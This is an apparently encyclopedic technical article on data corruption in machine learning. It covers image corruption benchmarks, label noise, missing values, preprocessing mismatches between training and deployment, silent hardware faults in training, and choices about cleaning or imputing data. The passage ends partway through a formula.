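# Data corruption in machine learning: how noise, blur, weather and pipeline errors affect image models, and what to do about it

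## What data corruption is and where it enters

Data corruption is the unintended alteration of data. In computing generally, the term covers errors that arise while a machine writes, reads, stores, sends or processes data, which can leave an image file with half its picture missing. In machine learning, it also covers sensor noise, snow on a lens, a wrong label in a training file and a resizing routine that changed between training and use, because each alters either the data a model learns from or the inputs it is later given.

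A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Convolution, the basic operation in many image networks, slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes how well the pixels at each position match a pattern, such as an edge. Developers tune a model on a training set and measure its performance on a test set, a separate collection of examples not used for tuning. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text.

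It is hard to tell by looking at a damaged image how the damage will affect a network's prediction. *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains why. A convolutional network bases its prediction on several sets of filter outputs, and how blur or speckle changes those outputs depends on the architecture and the kind of damage. Graininess that a person barely notices can change the prediction. Researchers therefore measure the effects of corruption, so they need a definition of it.

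### Corruption, attack and distribution shift

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied one along with ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 synthetic corruptions at five strengths to photographs from the ImageNet collection. They define a classifier's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

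In the formula, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label, both drawn from $D$, the distribution that also supplied the training data. A corruption function $c$, such as one that adds fog, turns the image into $c(x)$, which the classifier $f$ then labels. $P$ is the probability that this label equals $y$, which is the classifier's accuracy on images with that corruption. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this accuracy over all corruptions in the set $C$, weighting each by how often it occurs in the real world.

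That weighting matters. Suppose a sign classifier gets 70% right in fog and 40% right under motion blur. If fog makes up four fifths of the corruptions on its route and motion blur the rest, its robustness is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 64%. If the proportions are swapped, the same classifier scores 46%. Nobody knows the true frequencies for most applications, and ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight. Its summary score, mean corruption error, therefore counts frost as much as JPEG compression.

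An adversarial perturbation is a different thing: a small change that an attacker picks to make one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the matching quantity as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values and $b$ is a small limit on its size. This measure takes the minimum over all changes within that limit, which is the worst case, instead of the average over corruptions. Fog has no such limit and can obscure most of the picture, but it isn't chosen to fool a particular classifier. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, though the two are somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made predictions considerably steadier under small, common changes to an image.

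Distribution shift is a broader category than corruption and covers any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Corruption often causes a shift, but many shifts involve no corruption. For example, a classifier trained on Belgian road signs and used in Japan receives sharp, correct photographs of signs that were not in its training data. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) separates several such mismatches (blur or noise that differs from what real cameras produce, different scenes, different optics and codecs, different preprocessing) and argues against lumping them together as "real data are different", since each needs its own diagnosis and remedy. Data can also be corrupt with little shift, as may happen when the same scratched lens took both the training photographs and the ones in use.

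### One road sign, from street to prediction

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by the stage at which they arise: environment; sensor and optics; image processing and compression; and transfer and system. "Causal" here refers only to where a fault originates, not to causal inference in the statistical sense.

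When a car's camera photographs a stop sign on a wet evening, the image can be corrupted at four stages before it reaches the network. In the environment, rain, haze or snow between the sign and the lens reduces contrast or covers part of the sign. At the sensor and optics, low light adds noise, the car's movement blurs the image while the shutter is open, and a worn focus motor may leave the sign out of focus. Software then turns the raw sensor readings into a picture by filling in colours, setting white balance and brightness, reducing noise and compressing the result. A bad setting at any of these steps can tint the sign, reduce its contrast or break it into blocks. During transfer, a loose cable, a memory fault or a timing error can drop a frame, repeat it or scramble part of it. The network then receives the resulting image and may misclassify the sign.

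An early experiment, *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), measured how much such corruptions affect the recognition of road signs. It cropped signs from Belgian street footage, used visual-effects software to add rain, snow, haze, blur, dirt and other conditions at five levels, and tested classifiers trained on 7,292 clean signs. Darkening lowered accuracy by a few percent at most, because the preprocessing rescaled every image's brightness and so corrected most of the change. Severe blur or overexposure lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Codec errors, which shift pieces of the picture out of place, lowered it by at least 30% at the mildest level and at least 46% at the strongest. The classifiers were small (the one neural network had two convolutional layers), so current models may lose very different amounts. Temel and colleagues' explanation, that the worst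 conditions are those that lose or misplace the shapes in the image, is more likely to hold.

Codec errors also don't always fit the definition above, which assumes that $y$ is still the right answer after the corruption. If the error moves the sign completely out of the cropped area, no classifier could recover it, but the test still counts a mistake.

The stage where a fault arises does not determine what it looks like. Becker and colleagues therefore keep a separate axis for the visible effect, with eleven categories that include noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, exposure and occlusion. Blur shows why both axes are necessary. A soft-edged stop sign can come from at least three places:

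- **Defocus.** Aperture, focus control and the distance to the sign determine it, so a near sign may be sharp and a far one soft in the same frame. The remedy is at the lens.
- **Motion.** The camera and the sign moved relative to each other while the shutter was open. A shorter exposure helps, at the price of less light and therefore more noise.
- **Smoothing software.** A noise-reduction step averaged neighbouring pixels, often by the same amount across the whole frame. Someone has to change a setting.

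A team that looks only at the picture may skip all this and retrain the model on artificially blurred images. That leaves the cause of the blur in place and may not make the model robust to it. Becker and colleagues argue, but do not measure, that a detector that withstands a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" can still fail on defocus or motion blur that looks similar. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which further training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with others.

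This sorting is a convention, and in practice it is most useful as a list of places to look for corruption. Some cases fit more than one category. Becker and colleagues group impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) with sensor faults, while Hendrycks and Dietterich note that bit errors can cause it, which would place it at a later stage. A darkened image may come from nightfall or from a bad brightness setting.

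### Wrong labels, missing values, wrong values

Labels come from a person or a program deciding what an image shows, not from the camera, so none of the four stages covers them. As *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) explains, label corruption differs from input corruption because it changes the probability of each label given the input but not the distribution of the inputs. For example, the photographs of stop signs may all be fine, but some of them are labeled "yield".

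*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes several patterns that such mistakes can follow. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as with random typing errors. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class. These probabilities can be written as a table with one row per class, and the row for "no left turn" might give 90% to the correct label and 10% to "no right turn". In instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the individual image. This pattern is probably the most realistic for photographs, since annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred sign, so corruption in the image can lead to corruption in the label. Theorists also study label errors that an adversary selects, such as the "malicious" and "nasty" noise listed in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*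 (2026), but these belong with attacks.

Input values can be missing or wrong, and Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) define the two separately for tables of data in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*. Completeness is the share of entries that are present, so if 2 of 12 are missing, completeness is 5/6 and the corruption ratio $p$, the share of entries that are missing or wrong, is 1/6. For wrong categories, they count mismatches. For wrong numbers, they divide the average distance from the true value by the average true value, so recording an age of 40 as 41 lowers the score far less than recording it as 400. The ratio $p$ counts both errors equally.

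Missing values are easier to detect than wrong ones, because a program can check for an empty cell, but a plausible wrong number passes that check. Missing values can also easily become wrong ones. Many algorithms cannot process a gap, so someone fills it with a placeholder, such as −1 for age, and a linear model then treats −1 as a real age. The same problem occurs in images when a decoder fills a lost block with black, which is also a legitimate colour.

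### Clean or corrupted, in training and in use

A fault in the training data affects what the model learns. Once the model is in use and its weights are fixed, the same fault affects only the predictions made on corrupted inputs. The training data and the inputs can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four combinations.

| Training data | Data in use | Road-sign example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
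| Clean | Clean | Sharp daytime signs throughout | The baseline |
| Clean | Corrupted | Sharp signs in training, then fog on the road | Often a large loss |
| Corrupted | Clean | Training images from poor video, a good camera in the car | A small loss, if the damage is moderate |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Haze in both | Partial recovery if the corruptions match |

Budach and colleagues tested all four combinations on tabular data. They corrupted the training set, the test set, both or neither, and compared five classification algorithms on three datasets with the uncorrupted baseline. Missing values in the training set alone lowered performance surprisingly little, but missing values in the test set alone made the classifiers perform worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. The loss tended to be smaller when both sets had missing values. Incorrect values had a more gradual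 effect. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the test data got worse, and the linear models lost about 10% when quality was down to half. The models were simple and the errors artificial, so the overall pattern applies to image networks better than the exact numbers do.

Training on corrupted images can make a network less accurate on clean ones. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018), a network trained only on clear images classified 81% of clear test images correctly. With degraded images mixed into the training set, accuracy was between 76.2% and 80.5%, depending on the kind of degradation. On heavily hazy test images, a network trained only on that level of haze got 72.3% right, while one trained on a mixture of levels did slightly better, at 73.7%. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found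 the same trade-off with blur on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. More blurred images in training generally meant worse results on clean tests, but networks trained with little or no blur did badly on a fully blurred test set.

Training on corrupted images helps only if the corruptions closely match those the model meets in use. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) trained one network per distortion and tested each on the other distortions. Networks trained on either salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) or uniform noise performed close to chance on the other, although both look like grain to a person. Nobody can collect examples of every fault a camera might develop, so training on corrupted images can't protect a model against all of them.

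Wrong labels fit the table less well because a model in use receives no labels, so they can affect only training and testing. Budach and colleagues found that most of their algorithms lost no more than 10% when up to a fifth of the training labels were wrong. Errors in the test labels don't change the model, but they make it look worse than it is. With a fifth of the test labels wrong, the score was up to about 10% too low, enough to get a sound model rejected. When both sets had many label errors, the measured score began to rise again as the errors increased, presumably because the model had learned the same mistakes that the test marked as correct.

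## Preventing errors in storage, transfer and preprocessing

A team can stop a damaged file or a changed resizing routine from reaching its model because, unlike fog, these faults arise in equipment and software that the team controls. Checks along the data's route find many of them with little effort, though no single check covers the whole route.

### Five checks, from file to network

The first check is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from all the bytes of a file. The first server to receive an image computes the checksum and stores it separately. A program recomputes it after every later copy, and a different result means that at least one byte has changed. Such changes are rare, but large archives contain some. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month test in 2007 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The test wrote about 97 petabytes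 across 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in 800 million. At the same rate, a million photographs of 100 kilobytes each would contain a little over 100 bad bytes, perhaps all in one file.

A checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was first computed. It can't show that a photograph was already scrambled by then, or that a file was never written. *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case of missing files at Meta. During decompression, a machine sometimes computed the size of a non-empty file as 0, so the software skipped the file and it was missing from the database. A manifest, which lists every expected file with its size and checksum, would reveal such a gap.

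The next step is a decode test, which converts every image to pixels instead of reading only the header. It finds truncated files and unsupported formats. Some JPEG decoders fill the missing part of a picture with flat grey and issue only a warning, so the test should treat warnings as failures. It can still miss a flipped bit in the compressed data, because the file may decode at full size with its blocks shifted or discoloured.

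Schema and range checks compare each record with a description of what it must contain. For road signs, this might be three colour channels, pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label from a fixed list. These checks find greyscale scans, missing labels and misspelled classes. Rejecting images whose pixels all have the same value also catches dead sensors. However, the checks miss wrong values that are permitted, such as a "yield" label on a photograph of a stop sign.

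Comparing statistics from training and live data can reveal errors that affect many images. During training, the team records the average of each colour channel, the image sizes, the share of missing fields and the frequency of each predicted class, then computes the same figures on incoming data. On ImageNet, the average red value is 0.485 and the average blue value is 0.406, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the live system swapped red and blue, both averages would move by about 20 of the 255 brightness levels, a clear change over a few thousand images. The averages would not reveal faults that affect one image in a thousand, or small rounding differences that raise some pixels and lower others. The comparison can also cause false alarms, for example after the first snowfall, so someone has to look at the images.

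The last check is to run a fixed set of images, perhaps a hundred, through both the training pipeline and the live pipeline and compare the resulting arrays pixel by pixel, just before they enter the network. This is the most direct test for preprocessing mismatch, and it needs no labels. The images should be awkward to process, with fine stripes, strong reds and blues, odd widths or a rotation flag in the file. The team should switch off random steps such as cropping, which libraries implement differently. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) describes a Pillow version of random cropping that tries up to ten crops and then resizes the whole image if none fits, while other libraries can use different fallbacks and rounding.

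The fixed set can't reveal damage to other files. The test also passes if both pipelines contain the same error, but this usually affects the model little because it was trained on the same values. Resizing can also hide an earlier difference. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructed pairs of different images that became identical when the preprocessing of vision-language models halved their size. Comparing the arrays after decoding as well as at the end helps catch such differences and shows which step to repair.

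### How the same photograph becomes different numbers

Preprocessing mismatch usually appears when developers train a model on a server with one set of libraries, then run it on a phone or in a car with another. Both pipelines decode the file, convert colours, resize the picture, order the channels and scale the values, and they can differ at any of these steps.

JPEG stores each small block of an image as a mixture of cosine patterns, which the decoder adds back together. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, explains that some libraries use a faster, lower-quality version of this calculation and that implementations contain small numerical errors. The same file therefore gives slightly different pixels in Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, three common image and video libraries. Many hardware decoders also output NV12, a video format that uses 12 bits per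 pixel instead of the usual 24, and converting it to red, green and blue doesn't exactly reproduce the values of a direct decode.

Resizing can change much more. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 0, 255, 0, 255 alternates between black and white. Shrinking it to two pixels by taking every second pixel gives 0, 0, which is solid black, or 255, 255, which is solid white, if the sampling starts one pixel later. Averaging each pair instead gives 127.5, 127.5, the mid-grey that such stripes resemble from a distance.

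Image libraries can produce different results when resizing the same image. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) resized a specially made 6 × 6 image with the "nearest neighbour" method, which copies the closest original pixel. Pillow returned an entirely black image and OpenCV an entirely white one because they round positions differently. The differences are much smaller for ordinary photographs.

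The false black or white is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the smaller image turns into a pattern that wasn't there. Anti-aliasing prevents this by averaging over a wider area as the reduction gets larger. Bilinear interpolation, another common method, computes each new value from the two nearest pixels along each axis. That works when an image shrinks by half, because each new pixel replaces two old ones along each axis. But if the row 0, 255, 255, 0 shrinks to a single pixel, bilinear interpolation without anti-aliasing uses only the middle two and gives 255, while averaging the whole row gives 127.5.

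*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that Pillow widened its filters when shrinking an image, but that the PyTorch and TensorFlow settings then common for scoring image generators did not. The libraries still differ. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow widens its filters, as do PyTorch and JAX with anti-aliasing on. OpenCV's cubic and Lanczos methods keep a fixed width, while its "area" method averages over the pixels it replaces. Because "bicubic" in a configuration file doesn't fully specify the calculation, the team also needs to record the library, its version and the anti-aliasing setting.

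OpenCV loads colour channels in the order blue, green, red (BGR), while Pillow loads them as red, green, blue (RGB). If an RGB image is fed to a network that takes BGR input, a red stop-sign pixel with the values 200, 30, 30 is treated as blue. The array has the same shape and value range in either order, so a schema check won't catch the mistake.

Some scaling errors are easier to notice than others. A common recipe divides each pixel value by 255, subtracts the ImageNet average for that channel and divides by its standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a value of 128 becomes about 0.07. If the live system skips the division by 255, the same value becomes about 557, and someone will probably notice the bad predictions within minutes. Another common recipe maps 0 to −1 and 255 to 1. If the live system uses it with a network trained on the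 first recipe, the red value for white is 1 instead of 2.25, and images have less than half the contrast they had in training. The predictions may still look reasonable, so this error can go unnoticed for longer.

### Measured losses

*SysNoise* trained more than 20 image models with one standard pipeline, then tested them with parts of that pipeline changed. Its classifiers used ImageNet photographs loaded with NVIDIA's DALI library. The tests covered four decoders and 11 combinations of resizing method and library. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for four classifiers: ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network; MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers; and two newer, more accurate models.

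| Model | Original accuracy | Decoder, average loss | Resizing, average loss | Resizing, worst loss | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 3.59 |

The last column includes changes inside the network, such as storing numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. ResNet-50 lost 0.06 points from that change alone, but 1.09 points from the same change when it was added to the other mismatches, so testing each change separately can underestimate the total loss. Even EfficientNet-B4's loss of 2.32 points is larger than its advantage over the next smaller model in its family, which needs less than half the computation.

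Object detectors fared worse. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, started with a mean average precision of 37.36 (a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects) and lost 10.67 points with all changes combined. The choice of decoder had little effect. Much of the loss came from changes in how the network handled image edges and enlarged its internal feature maps, and in whether the code added one pixel when calculating a box. Comparing input pixels would miss all three, so the check should also run the fixed image set through the whole model and compare the final boxes.

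Some of these tests swap one resizing method for a very different one, but a careful team is more likely to change only the library by accident. In a separate experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.6% when tested with the same routine, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear resizing and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest neighbour. The results for the network trained with OpenCV's cubic method look wrong. It did better with Pillow's cubic method (76.5%) than with OpenCV's (74.8%), and all six of its scores are within 0.2 points of those for the network trained with Pillow's cubic method. A mix-up of the two libraries during training would explain this.

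The most reliable remedy is to use the same preprocessing code and settings in training and deployment. For a model that must run on many devices, *SysNoise* proposes "mix training", which picks a resizing method or decoder at random during training. With mixed resizing, ResNet-50 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six resizing methods tested, though its score with Pillow's bilinear resizing fell by about 0.4 points. General robustness methods were less useful. Training on altered images helped with decoders but not with resizing. TENT, which adjusts a model using the unlabelled images it receives in deployment, increased ResNet-50's average accuracy drop across decoders from 0.98 to 4.81 points.

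Vision-language models can lose far more from resampling than these classifiers did. Many also set the number of tiles or image tokens from the image's dimensions, so a rounding difference in an earlier resize could change how much visual input the model receives. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) tests pairs of images that differ by one pixel in height or width and fall on either side of a threshold where the number of tiles or tokens changes. For these models, the fixed set should include images just above and just below each threshold.

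### When the hardware computes the wrong value

All these checks depend on the computer calculating correctly. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces or stores a wrong value and reports no error. One cause is a bit flip in memory, for example when a cosmic ray turns a stored 0 into a 1. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data bits, which typically let it repair one flipped bit in the group and detect two.

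This protection covers stored values but not the circuits that do the arithmetic or the small registers that hold intermediate results, as Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. If a faulty core multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory will store and protect the 7. Some cores make such errors only with particular data, at certain temperatures or voltages, or after months of use.

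Meta (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of bit flip, and attributes the rise to denser chips. At that rate, a team with eight accelerators (the processors that train neural networks) has less than a 1% chance of having a faulty one, while an operator with 16,000 should expect about 16.

Silent corruption has also interrupted large training runs, though reports include only the events that someone noticed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions during Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, to silent corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, in a later job on about 32,000 processors to silent corruption or other numerical errors. This category is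 broader, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the problem grew. All 37 interruptions came from seven machines, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

The effect of such faults on a model is harder to establish, because operators remove bad machines as soon as they find them. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired them with healthy ones. They trained identical language models on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines then produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference between a failed machine and its healthy pair came from the hardware.

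The researchers first compared the outputs of individual parts of the network, overwriting wrong values so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the 15 bad machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. The researchers then compared gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight during training. The largest error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

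Finally, the researchers let the errors accumulate. The weights of models trained on good and bad machines drifted apart, but the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its data and is what engineers usually watch, looked nearly identical. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model on six question-answering tasks. Most results were about as good as on healthy hardware, and differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of one task, and the finished model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine.

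The comparisons slowed the machines down, and at least one made fewer errors as a result. A machine may therefore pass a light diagnostic test but fail under full load. Each model also ran entirely on one faulty machine, whereas in a large job one machine's errors mix with correct results from many others.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 processor and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the fault-free score. For the smaller model in 16-bit FP16 format, 16.7% of runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed score. In an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed score. A crash wastes computing time, but a degraded model that finishes normally may go into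 use. Some models whose loss looked normal also did worse on later language tests, so a normal loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware was sound.

These experiments used language models, and the percentages may not carry over to image networks. But both kinds of network run on the same processors and mostly perform matrix multiplication, so similar faults can affect both.

To find faulty hardware, Meta runs dedicated tests on each machine every 45 to 60 days, and shorter tests alongside normal work that cover the fleet in days. It also uses a tool that detects suspicious patterns in software crashes, and reports that this tool outperforms the testing methods by 41%. Salpekar and colleagues repeat a fixed training run on individual servers to find any that produce a different result.

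Other checks run during training. Poolside trains several copies of a model that should stay identical and periodically compares hashes, a form of checksum, of their weights. This helped find a machine whose errors had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. It also exposed software bugs, including one in the code that saved the model, which silently converted some numbers to another format. Ma and colleagues added checksums to each matrix multiplication, but these didn't detect errors reliably. The researchers concluded that repeating calculations may be the best option.

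Repeating every calculation would double the computation. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated only the calculations in which an error did lasting damage without showing up clearly elsewhere, and monitored the rest. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time on two small language models. They injected brief, random errors, but a permanently faulty circuit could give the same wrong answer twice, so it is safer to run the second calculation on a different machine.

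A small team can do that by running its fixed image set through the finished model on every machine, under full load, and comparing the outputs with stored ones from a trusted machine. Different processor types may round differently, so the comparison needs a small tolerance unless the hardware and software are identical. The test will miss a fault that depends on data outside the set, but it takes a few minutes and also reveals a damaged copy of the model's weights.

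## Deciding whether to clean, fill in or outnumber corrupted training data

Checks on storage and preprocessing stop new faults, but many teams inherit training data that is already damaged. They can clean it by restoring the correct values, fill the gaps with estimates, drop the damaged records, or collect enough new data to outnumber them. Cleaning is the obvious choice when the originals survive. If a script shrank a million photographs without anti-aliasing, rerunning it with the right setting takes only computing time. The choice is harder when the correct values are lost or a person would have to check each one.

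### What missing and wrong entries cost

*Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (Liu and Ma, 2025) compares several of these options in two experiments, one on language and one on traffic signals. Neither used images, so their percentages can't serve as limits for an image model. But the experiments measure the harm from missing entries separately from the harm from wrong ones.

For the language experiment, they used BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and kept its weights fixed. They trained classifiers on its output for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They replaced each word in the training sentences with probability $p$, using a marker for "missing" in some runs and a random word in others. The score is the average result on the eight tasks, minus the result expected from guessing.

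The traffic experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. Every six seconds, the program chose which lanes got a green light at a simulated junction, and it earned more reward when fewer cars were queuing. Nearly all of its 965 inputs recorded whether a short stretch of lane held a car. In the missing-data runs, each car went undetected with probability $p$, as would happen at a junction that detects cars by radio signals that only some of them send. In the noise runs, each stretch of lane took a random value with probability $p$, and the rewards became noisy too.

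The trained controller beat a fixed timer until about 80% of the cars were missing from the data, but it fell behind the timer once noise exceeded 10%. Training also became less stable as noise increased. Liu and Ma conclude that noise does more harm than missing data. This is right for this junction, but part of the gap comes from how they defined $p$. Noise of 10% randomises about 96 inputs and puts phantom cars in nearly 50 of them, while 10% missing data hides only one real car in ten.

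Which cars were missing also mattered. When Liu and Ma hid the far end of every lane, the score dropped sharply only after they had hidden about 70% of the lane's length, because distant cars have little effect on which light should turn green next. They warn that this figure may not hold for other tasks.

### Testing the formula

Liu and Ma describe the effect of missing data with

$$S = a\left(1-e^{-\lambda(1-p)}\right)$$

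Here $S$ is the model's score, $p$ is the share of data missing, $a$ sets the height of the curve and $\lambda$ sets its shape. They found $\lambda = 3.517$ for language and $7.493$ for signals. Dividing $S$ by its value at $p = 0$ removes $a$ and leaves the relative loss. For language with 30% missing, that is

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-3.517\times 0.7}}{1-e^{-3.517}} \approx 5.7\%$$

The table compares the formula's losses with those worked out from Liu and Ma's measured scores.

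| Share missing | Language, formula | Language, measured | Signals, formula | Signals, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 22% | 25% | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 69% | 65% | 47% | 44% |

The formula correctly predicts the general shape, a slow decline followed by a collapse. But it underestimates the loss from moderate damage, especially for signals, where the measured loss when 30% is missing is about six times what the formula predicts.

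A larger $\lambda$ means that patterns repeat more often in the data, so the task tolerates gaps better. Liu and Ma read it the opposite way, as evidence that the traffic task is more sensitive to corruption, but in the table signals lose less than language at every ratio, in both the formula and the measurements. This follows from their own derivation, which treats $\lambda$ as the number of times a useful pattern is expected to appear in the intact data, and $e^{-\lambda(1-p)}$ as the chance that it never appears in what is left. With half the data missing, a traffic pattern still appears 3.7 times on average and has a 2% chance of vanishing, compared with 1.8 times and 17% for a language pattern.

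Their view has better support than $\lambda$. A traffic score of zero corresponds to an average queue of 80 cars, which is far worse than a fixed timer achieves. The controller lost roughly 10% of its lead over the timer with 30% of the data missing and a third with 60% missing, slightly more than the language classifiers lost. It was also very sensitive to noise, but Liu and Ma fitted $\lambda$ only to missing data.

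### When a guess is worse than a gap

Filling a gap with an estimate, known as imputation, can recover information, but a bad estimate replaces a missing value with a wrong one. To find the break-even point, Liu and Ma restored the missing entries and then replaced a chosen share of them with random values. When up to 40% of the words were missing, filling them in helped the language classifiers as long as fewer than about 68% of the restored words were wrong. With more words missing, it helped even at higher error rates. The break-even error rate for the traffic controller was much lower and stayed below the share of missing data, so with 30% of cars missing, a method that got 30% of its entries wrong would do harm.

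Part of this difference comes from whether the gaps are marked. In the text, a marker shows exactly which words are missing. An undetected car leaves what looks like an ordinary empty stretch of road, so an imputation method has to consider every empty stretch and can add a car to any of them. The same applies to images. A team can repair only the lost blocks of a picture if the decoder reports them, but not if it paints them black without reporting them, so it is worth recording what was missing before anyone fills it in.

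Liu and Ma also tried real imputation methods. Filling gaps with words similar to the surrounding ones made the classifiers clearly worse. Using BERT to predict the missing words raised the score by 0.046 at 30% missing, about ten times the standard error, though they ran this test on a tenth of the data to save time. For traffic, they added a car wherever enough neighbouring stretches of road were occupied. With 60% of cars missing, this lowered the score by 22 points, with a standard error of 15, so it may have made no difference.

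### How far extra data helps

More data raised the scores in both experiments but didn't fully make up for the corruption. Liu and Ma report that the number of examples needed to reach a given score grew exponentially with the share of data missing, and that they couldn't reach some scores however much data they used.

Missing data does more harm than their explanation of the formula would predict, probably because a gap can also change what an example teaches. If gaps only made useful patterns rarer, enlarging a dataset with 60% missing to 2.5 times its size would make each pattern appear as often as before, and the loss would disappear. But if "not" is missing from "the film was not good", the classifier receives a negative review whose clearest word is "good", and a thousand more reviews with random gaps will include many like it.

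Before paying for more data, a team can run a small version of this experiment on its own task. The team takes a few thousand records known to be clean, damages them at the rate found in the full dataset, and trains one model on the damaged records, one on the repaired records and one on twice as many damaged records. The differences in score show roughly how much each option would help, if the artificial damage resembles the real damage.

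### Why the values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three reasons a value may be missing, and *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to corrupted values in general. Suppose every photograph of a road sign comes with a brightness reading from a light sensor. If a loose connector drops readings regardless of anything else, they are missing completely at random. If one camera model drops more readings than another and the records include the model, the readings are missing at random, which despite the name means that the gaps depend only on values the team has. If the sensor fails in strong sunlight, the readings are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the missing values themselves.

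Sunlight failures are the hardest to deal with. If the true readings are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 and the sensor loses the 100, the average of the rest is 25 instead of 40. Filling the gap with 25 or dropping the record keeps this error, and a million more readings from the same sensor will reproduce it. The surviving readings also look normal, so someone has to test the sensor or compare it with another one to find the error. Credit records can have the same problem if applicants with large debts leave the debt field blank.

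Dropping incomplete records is safest when values are missing completely at random, but it can be wasteful. If a table has 20 columns and each is missing 5% of its values independently, only about 36% of the rows are complete ($0.95^{20}$). Dropping the other 64% would discard rows in which most of the values are present.

Degraded photographs are rarely a random sample. Blurred photographs of signs come mostly from dusk and from fast roads, so deleting them also deletes most of the examples of those conditions. But networks trained partly on degraded images tend to do somewhat worse on clear ones. A reasonable rule is to keep a degraded photograph if a person can still tell which sign it shows and the model will be used on similar pictures. If a person can't tell, the photograph should be removed because its label is a guess.

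### Columns of known poor quality

Sometimes a team knows that a column is unreliable, for example because it comes from an old sensor, but not which values are wrong. Sabella and colleagues propose QuAIL, a training method for tabular data that uses this knowledge without repairing the data.

QuAIL multiplies every column by an adjustable number, called a gate, before the values enter the network. Training adjusts these gates along with the network's weights, but adds a penalty for moving them:

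$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j\,(g_j-h_j)^2$$

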